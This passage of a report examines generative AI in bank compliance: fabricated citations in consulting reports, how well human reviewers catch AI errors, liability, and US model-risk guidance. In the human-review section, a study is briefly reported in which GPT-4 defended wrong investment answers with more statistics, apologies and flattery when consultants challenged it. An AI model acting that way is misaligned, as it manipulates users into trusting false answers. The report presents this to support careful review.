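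Incident databases are useful for finding such cases but less reliable for the details. The OECD's database entry, *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026), describes "numerous fabricated legal citations", while Legal Cheek mentions one nonexistent case alongside other kinds of error. The OECD labels the entry's summary as AI-generated.

### Deloitte Australia's review of welfare penalties

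In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000 (about US$290,000), according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). The task resembled compliance work because Deloitte had to give independent assurance about an automated system that applies rules to people, although the client was not a financial firm.

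DEWR published the report in July 2025. Newsday (2025) reported that it contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment and references to academic papers that did not exist. The quotation was the more serious error because judgments are part of the law in Australia, so an invented quotation can misstate the law as badly as a false article number.

Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, spotted the errors. Paoli (2025) reports that he became suspicious of a book he had never heard of. The report attributed the book to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and gave a publisher, year and page numbers, according to a journalist's enquiry in correspondence that DEWR later released. On 27 August the journalist also asked about the report's case citations, and DEWR forwarded the questions to Deloitte that afternoon. A corrected version appeared on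 3 October, about three months after the flawed one became public.

Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The letter does not mention AI, but Deloitte disclosed in the corrected report that it had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that provides OpenAI's models (EMARKETER, *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms*). Deloitte has also acknowledged that the references were false. The AI very likely invented them, though this has not been formally established.

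The firm maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. If so, the false references never supported those findings, and readers who took the references as evidence were misled about how well founded the report was.

### Research published by the largest accounting firms

The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit and advise many of the world's banks, and all four have faced public criticism over false references. AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, reports that Deloitte's Canadian firm also had to amend a report, a month after the Australian refund.

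The other three cases involve research that the firms published under their own names, and there is no evidence that a bank used it for compliance. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, investigated all three. The OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) and *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) summarise two of the investigations, and Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* covers the third.

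| Firm | Publication | Alleged errors | Firm's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | October 2025 report on AI agents | Only 5 of 45 citations accurate | Withdrew the report and began an internal investigation |
| EY Canada | 2025 cybersecurity report | Up to 60% of references hallucinated | Withdrew the report |
| PwC Middle East | Four reports from 2024 to 2026 | Fake footnotes and invented citations | Updated a few citations and said it had quality controls |

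Anyone can check whether a cited study exists, but attributing a fake one to AI is an inference unless the firm confirms it. GPTZero has a commercial interest in drawing that inference. Broken links, which ThePrint lists among the problems in PwC's reports, are weaker evidence because links to genuine studies also break when websites move their pages.

The Swiss bank UBS, the UK's National Health Service and Swiss Federal Railways, as well as GPTZero, challenged KPMG's report. The three organizations said that its claims about their use of AI were inaccurate or misleading, according to People Matters' *KPMG withdraws AI report after UBS, NHS and Swiss Railways dispute claims*. The report had been in circulation for about eight months, during which a compliance team comparing its controls with those of other banks could have relied on a false description of UBS.

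Retrieval would not prevent this kind of error and could spread it. An assistant that searches the web may find such a report, summarise it accurately and link to a well-known firm's website. GPTZero's researchers warned that false reports from these firms could mislead later research in this way. In September, Gaetano (2026) wrote in *False info, real problems* that even the largest accounting firms had not yet brought hallucinations under control.

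### False documents with no documented role for generative AI

Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sold what it marketed as AI-powered certification under security and privacy standards. In 2026 it faced accusations of fraud. The anonymous writer deepdelver alleged in *Delve* that the company gave customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, and produced identical audit reports for all of them. Inc. reports that Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, and that several customers are moving to competitors.

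These remain allegations, and they describe people using templates to fake compliance, not a language model's mistakes. The accuser says customers who refused the fake evidence had to do most of the work by hand, "with little real automation or AI".

In March 2026 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the Bank of London and its parent company £2 million for misleading it about their capital, including by submitting fabricated documents. The report of the fine in The Paypers (2026) does not mention AI. The failings began in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and a false document is not in itself a sign that a language model wrote it.

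### What supervisors and surveys add

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services*, a collection of examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contact with the industry and firms' tests in its AI Lab. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins, writing in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), say it covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. They expect closer scrutiny and advise firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples.

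Other lawyers expect penalties, warning that the FCA has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. That number is not a count of AI errors. It could include firms that failed to assign responsibility for a system that has so far given correct answers. It could also miss firms that keep good records but have a false statement in their policies.

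In a survey reported by Hodge (2026) in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*, compliance teams that skip checks on AI output were nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that do the checks. But a team that skips these checks may be careless about much else, and its firm could have been fined for something unrelated to AI. Researchers would need to trace each fine to its cause to show that unchecked output led to the fines.

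### Why the lack of bank cases is weak evidence of safety

Before an AI error at a bank becomes public, someone has to notice it and trace it to a language model, and a supervisor has to learn of it. The supervisor must then impose a public penalty and mention AI in the announcement.

Suppose that each of the first three steps has a 50% chance, a public penalty follows in 10% of the remaining cases, and half of the announcements mention AI. The chance that a given error becomes a public AI case is then

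0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.6%.

The public record could be empty even if banks had made many errors. For example, under a set of invented probabilities, if banks made 100 serious errors, there would be a 53% chance that none became public as an AI case.

Tracing an error to an AI tool is difficult because banks often lack the necessary records. RegTech Analyst's *AI governance gap puts UK finance at risk* reports that several institutions could not account for all the AI tools in use. If an employee copies a chatbot's mistake into a policy, the document carries the employee's name, and an investigator who later finds the mistake will probably attribute it to human error. Many banks would also struggle to report a failure they did recognise. Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, describes a Wolters Kluwer study in which most banks were unprepared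 to stop or report a malfunctioning AI model.

Supervisors keep most of what they learn confidential. In the United States, a bank generally may not publish the contents of its examination reports. If an examiner finds that a policy misstates a rule, the bank usually corrects the policy and repays any customers who lost money. The public sees nothing unless the breach is serious enough for formal action. Banks also correct many errors before an examiner arrives, and have little reason to announce them.

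Even a public penalty may not reveal that AI was involved. To penalise a bank for failing to reimburse fraud victims, a regulator has to show that the bank broke the rule, but not whether a lawyer or a language model misread it.

Regulators are more likely to mention AI when someone has used it for deliberate misconduct. In August 2026 the Sichuan office of China's securities regulator penalised an investor who had used AI to write 17 false articles, some claiming that a chemical company's boilers had broken down and others that an earthquake had damaged its plant. He had also traded futures in the product the company makes. The regulator confiscated 85,000 yuan in profits and fined him 400,000 yuan, according to 安卓 (2026), in *四川一男子2年前用AI编造“小作文”被追查*.

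Enforcement is also slow. The Chinese investor published his articles in November 2023, more than two and a half years before the penalty. The Bank of London's failings ended in May 2024, 22 months before its fine. At that pace, a misreading that entered a bank's policy in late 2025 and stayed there until the end of 2026 might not lead to a public penalty until late 2028.

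## Human review and legal responsibility

Human review is the most common safeguard on AI in compliance, so a misreading normally has to get past a person before it enters a bank's policy. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves the output before anyone uses it, as BBVA's lawyers do with draft answers for branches. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it, with the authority and practical ability to intervene. Monitoring is a weak safeguard for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, links the level of human involvement to several factors, including a system's possible consequences. ("Super intelligence" is the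 OCC's term for AI.)

### What gets past a reviewer

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an assistant gives 10,000 answers a year, 3% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. The number of wrong answers that staff go on to use is

10,000 × 0.03 × (1 − 0.80) = 60.

If reviewers caught only half of the errors, the number would be 150.

An average catch rate can also hide a low catch rate for the errors that matter most. Suppose 200 of the 300 errors are easy to notice, such as invented articles, and the other 100 are omissions. If reviewers catch 95% of the first group and half of the second, the overall catch rate is still 80%, but 50 of the 60 missed errors are omissions.

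A more accurate model does not necessarily reduce the number of errors that reviewers miss. If the error rate fell to 1% but reviewers became less attentive and caught only 40% of errors, 60 errors would still get through in every 10,000 outputs. Research described by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's journal, gives an economic reason to expect this drop in attention. The pay needed to keep people checking consistently rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable.

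Careful review is also slow. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 checks would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs* (2025), which concerns the financial industry, warns that manually verifying every output can cancel the efficiency gains. Errors do get through. In a survey covered by Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26% of executives said AI errors had reached their board or an outside audience.

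### How well people catch errors

There is little experimental evidence on bank compliance staff. The closest is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026), which studied debt collection cases in the Superior Court of Los Angeles. Companies that buy unpaid consumer debts often win these cases by default because the borrower never responds. Court staff must first check that the claim meets legal requirements, such as that the company sued within four years of the last payment.

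The team trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The files averaged about 55 pages. A randomly chosen group worked with an assistant built on GPT-4.1, which recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and quoted evidence from the file. Software confirmed that each quotation appeared in the file before the model wrote its explanation. The researchers judged accuracy against the majority view of three trained annotators.

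| Requirement | Student alone | Assistant alone | Student with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof of agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

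Students' average accuracy rose from about 88% to 94% when they used the assistant, and they spent 26% less time on each requirement. The assistant alone was slightly less accurate than the students who used it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an assistant helps reviewers than that human review improves on the assistant's work.

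Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they sometimes over-relied on it and accepted mistakes that students working alone would have avoided. Overall accuracy still improved because correct recommendations helped students more often than wrong ones misled them.

These accuracy figures partly reflect how rare defects were. Only 6 of the 204 reviews involved a defective chain of ownership, so a student who approved every case would have scored 97% on that requirement, higher than either group's score. Both groups found only half of the six defects. A bank should therefore measure the share of errors its reviewers catch as well as their overall accuracy.

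One objection to this concern about AI errors is that unaided staff make mistakes too. An audit by Worledge and colleagues of 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the debt buyer supports this objection. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% needed corrections before judgment. Court attorneys spent an average of about four minutes on each case. The students working alone had more time and an explicit checklist, so they were probably a stronger baseline than the court's usual process.

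A bank should compare an AI assistant with its current process rather than with perfection. It should also consider how errors are distributed, because an assistant may repeat the same misreading of a rule in hundreds of answers, while ten employees are likely to misread it in different ways.

Evidence from banking and human resources suggests that people can reject a lot of AI advice without filtering out the bad advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre asked about 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to make lending or hiring decisions with AI recommendations. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The recommendations did not come from generative AI, but compliance reviewers could make the same mistake.

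Reviewers can also trust AI too little. In an experiment described by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), auditors assessed the discount rate a client had used to convert future income into present value. A specialist correctly warned every auditor that the rate was aggressive, and the researchers varied only how much the specialist had relied on AI. According to Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, auditors who felt that their AI skills were inadequate defensively gave less weight to sound AI-supported advice. The same reaction could lead a compliance reviewer to dismiss a correct warning that an exemption does not apply.

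The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A compliance tool similarly discourages corrections if reviewers can approve a suggestion with one click but must explain every rejection in writing.

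Questioning the model does not replace checking the source. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to recommend an investment. When they challenged its answers, it responded with more statistics, apologies and flattery to support them, even when the answers were wrong. Newer models may react differently. In the AI Act test, GPT-5.5 sometimes changed a correct answer when challenged.

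### Designs that help

Having reviewers answer a question before they see the AI's answer can reduce over-reliance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on questions where the model's confidence was low, showing people its top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right, but produced no significant gain when it was wrong. Another group worked on smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. They showed less sign of over-reliance, but on questions the model got right, they scored 25 points lower than people who saw its answers.

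Reviewers who answer before seeing the AI's output benefit only if they keep their answer when it is good. In a trial with about 100 law students, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, some students who had written strong memos made them worse when revising them with AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a procedure for combining accountants' judgements with AI advice but acknowledges that its tests cannot isolate the effect of making an independent estimate. Because answering first takes about as long as doing the work without AI, banks will probably want to reserve it for decisions with serious consequences.

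Asking reviewers to explain their decisions takes less time. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) randomly assigned 129 students to review AI suggestions on a written proposal with or without having to justify each decision. Half the suggestions contained deliberate flaws, such as fictitious references. Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, which is still high, compared with 65% in the other group. They were no less likely to accept sound suggestions, but many of their reasons were superficial.

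The questions reviewers are asked can also affect how much they rely on AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested 214 people on writing tasks. Asking them to identify the assumptions behind an AI's plan reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. However, participants thought it was more helpful to imagine changing a step of the plan. A bank that chooses its review procedure based on staff preference may therefore pick a less effective one.

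A bank can require reviewers to open the cited source before they approve an AI's answer. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) recommends directing reviewers to the cited records instead of the AI's summary. This should help reviewers catch unsupported claims, but not omissions unless the software also displays related provisions.

But extra information can distract reviewers. The FCA's *Research Note* on explaining credit decisions tested whether consumers could spot errors. Listing the data behind a decision made it harder for them to notice wrong inputs but helped them challenge faulty logic, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*.

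Software can check citations before a person reads them, but it currently produces many false alarms. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, which is older than the current leading models, had a recall of 84% and an F1 of 55%, which together imply a precision of about 41%, meaning that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false.

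Sampling measures how many errors remain after review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the AI, to check whether they are approving answers without reading them. In the illustrative example, 60 of 10,000 answers remain wrong. A random sample of 500 would contain about three of them, with a 5% chance of containing none, so sampling would leave most of the errors in place.

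Seeded errors are wrong answers that the bank gives reviewers to test whether they notice them. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. At those rates, reviewers would miss between about 35 and 100 of the 300 errors in the example. The seeded errors must resemble real ones, including omissions, or the estimate will be too high. The bank must also remove any seeded errors that reviewers miss before staff use the answers.

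*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts this kind of test with a checklist that covers only whether the reviewer has been trained. Exposure to errors may also make people more careful. In a survey of 380 Indian law students for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often, although self-reports cannot establish that the experience changed their behaviour.

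### Who answers for a wrong interpretation

A bank is responsible for breaking a rule even if it did so because it relied on a language model. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC holds that AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations. The bank must correct the breach and compensate customers where the law requires it, whether a person or a model wrote the mistaken policy.

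Senior managers can also be personally liable. In the UK, the FCA can take action against the senior manager responsible for the area where a breach occurred if that person did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The FCA has to prove that failure, so evidence of how the bank tested the assistant and how much time it gave reviewers could decide the case. The United States has no equivalent regime for all banks, though banking agencies can fine individuals and ban them for serious misconduct. An opinion article in American Banker suggests testing whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes.

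An outside adviser may owe the bank damages for negligent advice, but the bank remains responsible to its regulator. Advisers will find it hard to plead ignorance of AI's weaknesses. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) notes that lawyers in early cases often said they did not know AI could invent information. Since 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 and guidance from several states have weakened that defence by telling lawyers to understand the technology before using it for clients.

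Courts have not treated errors from well-known legal AI products more leniently than those from general chatbots, according to a specialist quoted by TechNewsWorld. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a tool from the legal publisher Westlaw.

The software supplier's liability depends mainly on its contract with the bank. Standard terms usually cap damages and make the customer responsible for checking outputs, so a bank that wants compensation for wrong answers has to negotiate for it. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* notes that a supplier contract may protect the bank's data but does not control how employees use the tool. The EU's new product liability law covers software, but it compensates individuals for harm such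 as injury or damaged property, not companies for regulatory fines.

### Records, privilege and supervisory information

Record-keeping rules depend on the activity. US banks must keep each suspicious activity report and its supporting documentation for five years after filing. The FCA requires UK firms to keep orderly records sufficient for it to monitor their compliance. Both rules predate chatbots and do not make clear which prompts a firm must keep. A cautious firm would save the question, the model version, the retrieved passages, the output, and the reviewer's changes and approval. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, gives similar advice to auditors and warns that an inspector cannot tell an undocumented check from one that never happened. Once a firm expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting relevant records.

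In the United States, legal privilege lets a client withhold from an opponent in court confidential communications with a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. Sharing those communications with outsiders can end the protection. A compliance officer who asks a chatbot about a rule is not talking to a lawyer, so the exchange is unlikely to be privileged on its own. Pasting a lawyer's memo into a personal chatbot account is riskier, because an opponent could argue that the bank has given up privilege over the memo. A business account with strict confidentiality terms strengthens the bank's position but does not guarantee protection. Federal law does allow a bank to give privileged material to its banking supervisor without losing privilege against anyone else.

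Confidential supervisory information, such as examination reports and related correspondence, belongs to the supervisor, and a bank may not disclose it without permission unless an exception applies. The OCC's rule allows a bank to share it for business purposes with its own staff, lawyers and auditors, and with consultants who agree in writing not to pass it on or use it for anything other than the contracted work. It is unclear whether every AI supplier would qualify as a consultant, so a bank should settle this before staff put an examiner's findings into an outside model to draft a reply. Even if the model runs on the bank's own computers, the bank must restrict access to saved prompts and outputs, because these may contain copies of privileged or supervisory documents.

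## Whether a language model counts as a model under United States guidance

A bank must obey the law whatever tools its staff use, but how thoroughly US supervisors expected it to test a tool long depended on whether the tool was a "model". A language model that produces only text was probably not a "model" under the 2011 guidance, although the wording was open to interpretation. The guidance that replaced it on 17 April 2026 explicitly excludes generative AI and AI agents and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them. In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing such systems, but the framework does not bind banks.

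### The 2011 and 2026 definitions

The Federal Reserve and the OCC together issued the 2011 guidance, which bankers usually call by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. All three agencies issued the replacement, SR 26-2. The table compares the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, with the 2011 text as quoted in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm that filed the faulty bankruptcy motion.

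| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What a model is | A "quantitative method, system, or approach" | The same, but "complex" |
| What it applies | "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" | "statistical, economic, or financial theories" |
| What it produces | "quantitative estimates" | "quantitative estimates" |
| What the text excludes | Anything without quantitative output | Also simple arithmetic, rule-based software with no such theory behind it, and generative and agentic AI |
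| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No set interval |

Both texts require a quantitative result. SR 11-7 allowed the input to consist entirely of words or expert judgement, provided that the output was quantitative. A system that reads a customer's file and returns a risk score of 72 could therefore be a model, while one that reads the same file and returns a written summary could not. (The UK's definition for banks, by contrast, includes qualitative output.)

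The argument that a language model counts as a model because it computes probabilities is weak. A language model does compute a probability for every possible next token, and a probability is a quantitative estimate. SR 11-7 also divided a model into three parts, which supply data and assumptions, turn them into estimates, and translate the estimates into useful business information. On this reading, the token probabilities are the estimates and the finished paragraph is the business information. But the probability that "30" follows "EUR" is an estimate about wording, not about the bank's customers, capital or legal duties. The same reasoning would also classify the predictive text on an employee's phone as a model.

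The OCC had made this question less important for national banks. Its 2021 handbook for examiners advised that risk management should match the risk of the task the AI supports, whether or not the bank classed the AI as a model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the new guidance, withdrew both that handbook and SR 11-7.

Some older compliance tools may also no longer count as models. Fuzzy matching of names against sanctions lists is a mathematical technique with a quantitative result, so it arguably met the 2011 definition. But it involves no statistical, economic or financial theory, and many versions are not complex. The agencies did not say how complex a method must be, so banks have to decide that themselves.

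Under SR 26-2, the materiality of a model that remains covered depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions rely on its output. The agencies generally consider models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements riskier than other models. A conventional model for detecting money laundering therefore ranks high, but a language model that takes over part of the same work falls outside the guidance.

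A bank is still expected to control a system that falls outside the guidance. Footnote 3, which contains the exclusion, calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and states that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. It does not specify what those controls should be.

### How much weight the guidance carries

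The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if it relies on many complex models or does business beyond ordinary community banking. SR 11-7 originally had no minimum bank size, although the FDIC set one of $1 billion when it adopted the text. Sullivan & Cromwell notes that $30 billion appears to match the OCC's cutoff for supervising banks as community banks. The OCC had already begun to relax its approach to those banks in 2025 by clarifying that they did not have to validate models every year.

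Even a bank above the threshold does not have to follow SR 26-2. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, however, they add that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. For example, if a bank never validates the statistical model that picks out suspicious payments, the missing validation should not bring criticism by itself. But if the model overlooks payments that the bank was legally required to report, supervisors can act on the missing reports.

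The other half of the exception, for unsafe or unsound practices, may now be harder to use. On 27 August the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners to material financial risks and limit how far they look back (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, the agencies want examiners to focus less on process and documentation. Poor test records for a compliance chatbot look like a documentation problem, so an examiner may struggle to criticise them until the chatbot has contributed to a breach or a large loss. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked the regulators to scrap such policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

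SR 11-7 was not formally binding either, but it referred repeatedly to "supervisory expectations", and banks could not be sure what would happen if they ignored it. An opinion article in American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress and lets Congress overturn them. The Act's definition of a rule includes many non-binding statements, so the finding does not mean banks were legally required to follow SR 11-7.

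The exclusion of generative AI therefore changes less than it seems to. Even if SR 26-2 covered a bank's compliance chatbot, the bank could skip validation without facing criticism for that alone. The greater loss is practical, because compliance officers who want money and staff to test a chatbot now have less guidance to cite. SR 11-7 set out in detail who should validate a model, how independent they should be and what the board should approve. Compliance officers could point to those passages even if the chatbot was not strictly a model. SR 26-2 has fewer such details and states that it does not apply to generative AI.

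### The withdrawn statement on money-laundering systems

In April 2021 the agencies explained how SR 11-7 related to systems for detecting and reporting money laundering. Whether such a system was a model depended on the bank, but the agencies gave two examples of systems that were not models. One was a simple, stand-alone tool that flags transactions based on a single factor. The other was a system that adds up cash transactions at a bank's branches for the reports US banks must file on large cash transactions. The agencies also confirmed that SR 11-7 was non-binding and that banks did not have to duplicate independent tests.

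They withdrew this statement in April 2026. The new exclusions for simple arithmetic and rule-based software probably cover its two examples, so the withdrawal has little effect on those. It matters more for systems that combine rules, statistics and a language model. SR 26-2 does not mention money laundering, so a bank has to apply the general definition to each component itself.

Banks still have a duty to test after the withdrawal, because the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, separately requires an independent audit function to test a bank's anti-money-laundering programme. That programme includes alert review, so the auditors can examine an agent that closes alerts whether or not it counts as a model. The Act does not specify how to test such an agent.

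### Four compliance tools under each text

The agencies have not published rulings on particular language-model tools, so the answers below are readings of the two texts.

| Tool | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers staff questions about rules | Probably not a model | Outside |
| Language model that gives customers a risk score | A model | Outside if it writes the score as text; arguably inside if it does not |
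| Language model that writes fixed rules for ordinary software | The language model is probably not a model; the rules may be | The language model is outside, and usually the rules are too |
| Agent that closes alerts | Open to argument | Outside |

The chatbot returns a paragraph, so it lacks the quantitative output that both texts require, and footnote 3 excludes it in any case. The status of its search software is less clear, because that software gives passages numerical scores and doesn't generate text. Read literally, SR 26-2 could cover the component that finds the passages but not the one that uses them to write the answer. Testing only the search would be a mistake, because an omission can occur at either stage.

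A language model that produces a risk score is the clearest example of a model under SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance. Suppose it reads a new customer's application and press coverage, then rates the customer's money-laundering risk at 72 out of 100. The input is text and the output is a number, which SR 11-7 expressly allowed. The system also meets the main definition in SR 26-2, and only footnote 3 excludes it.

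Whether footnote 3 applies may depend on how the developer built the system. Usually the language model writes its score as text, such as "72," which is plainly generative. But a developer can also replace the part that chooses words with a small statistical layer trained to convert the network's internal numbers into a score. That version generates no text, and SR 26-2 still applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. The guidance does not define "generative," so a bank could reasonably classify only the first version as generative, even if both gave the same customers the same scores. Treating both as models would be safer, since an error in either would affect customers in the same way.

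Rules written by a language model involve two systems, the language model itself and the software that runs the rules. Suppose a bank asks a language model for a program that adds up each customer's cash deposits for the day and flags totals above the reporting threshold. The program runs without the language model, and the same deposits always give the same result. The 2021 statement did not treat this kind of system as a model, and SR 26-2 excludes simple arithmetic.

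The program can still be wrong. If it counts each branch separately, a customer whose cash deposits at two branches exceed the threshold only in total will not trigger the legally required report. Supervisors could act on that violation even though neither system was a model.

The answer could differ if the language model had analysed years of transactions to find the thresholds that best separate suspicious customers from innocent ones. SR 26-2 excludes rule-based software only if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies its design or use, and a statistical analysis would underlie these rules. The bank would then have to decide whether the rules were complex and whether a yes-or-no flag is a quantitative estimate. This tool is the easiest of the four to check before use, because staff can read the rules and run them on past transactions. The rules also stay the same when the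 supplier updates the language model.

Under SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, a bank could argue that an agent's decision to "close" an alert is not a quantitative estimate. An examiner could reply that the agent is estimating whether the customer is laundering money and expressing the result as yes or no, and that SR 11-7 listed "informing business decisions" among the uses of models. If the agent closed every alert with a score below 20, the scoring method would count as a model under SR 11-7, even if the agent did not.

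SR 26-2 settles the argument by excluding agentic AI, but it still covers the software that raises the alerts if that software is a complex statistical model. The guidance can therefore apply to the decision to flag a customer but not to the agent's decision to close the alert, even though wrongly closing an alert can let a criminal through just as failing to raise one can.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

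The OCC issued its framework on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title's term for AI comes from an executive order issued that autumn and also covers the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". In a footnote, the OCC explains that SR 26-2 applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is therefore more applicable to generative AI and agents. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

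The framework creates no new requirements. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks still have good reason to read it, because it shows what examiners may look at. The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six "pillars", and human control and cybersecurity each appear in two of them.

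| Pillar | Components |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | Human control; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human control; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
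| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; suppliers; internal audit and independent challenge |

Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If a chatbot misstates a rule, that is a compliance risk, and the bank should manage it with its other compliance risks. The bank does not have to add up its AI risk across the bank or set a separate limit on how much it will accept.

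SR 26-2 recommends assessing risk in aggregate where models share data, assumptions or methods, but it does not cover language models. Banks therefore do not need to add up their AI risk, and they could overlook the danger that one model's misreading gets past several lines of defence. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC mentions concentrations among the subjects that a bank's internal reports may include, so a bank that wants to track shared models can do so in those reports.

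The framework illustrates how a bank could sort its AI uses into risk tiers, based on the possible consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people oversee it. Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse an action, how sensitive the data is, what the system has permission to do, and which other systems depend on it. Technical sophistication does not decide the tier. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

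By these criteria, the agent that closes alerts should rank highest of the four tools, because it acts without prior review and the bank may never reopen the alert. The risk score comes next if it determines which customers staff examine closely. The chatbot is harder to place. It cannot act and an employee reads every answer, which suggests a low tier, but its answers can become policy. A bank that puts every internal assistant in its lowest tier would be relying on human review more than the experiments justify.

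Before a bank uses a system, it may record what the system is for, what it is not for, who can use it, which data it can reach and what actions it can take. For the chatbot, the record might allow questions about published rules but prohibit drafting suspicious activity reports or deciding whether a particular customer qualifies for an exemption. It could also require a lawyer to review any answer that would change a policy. An examiner could then compare the record with how staff use the chatbot.

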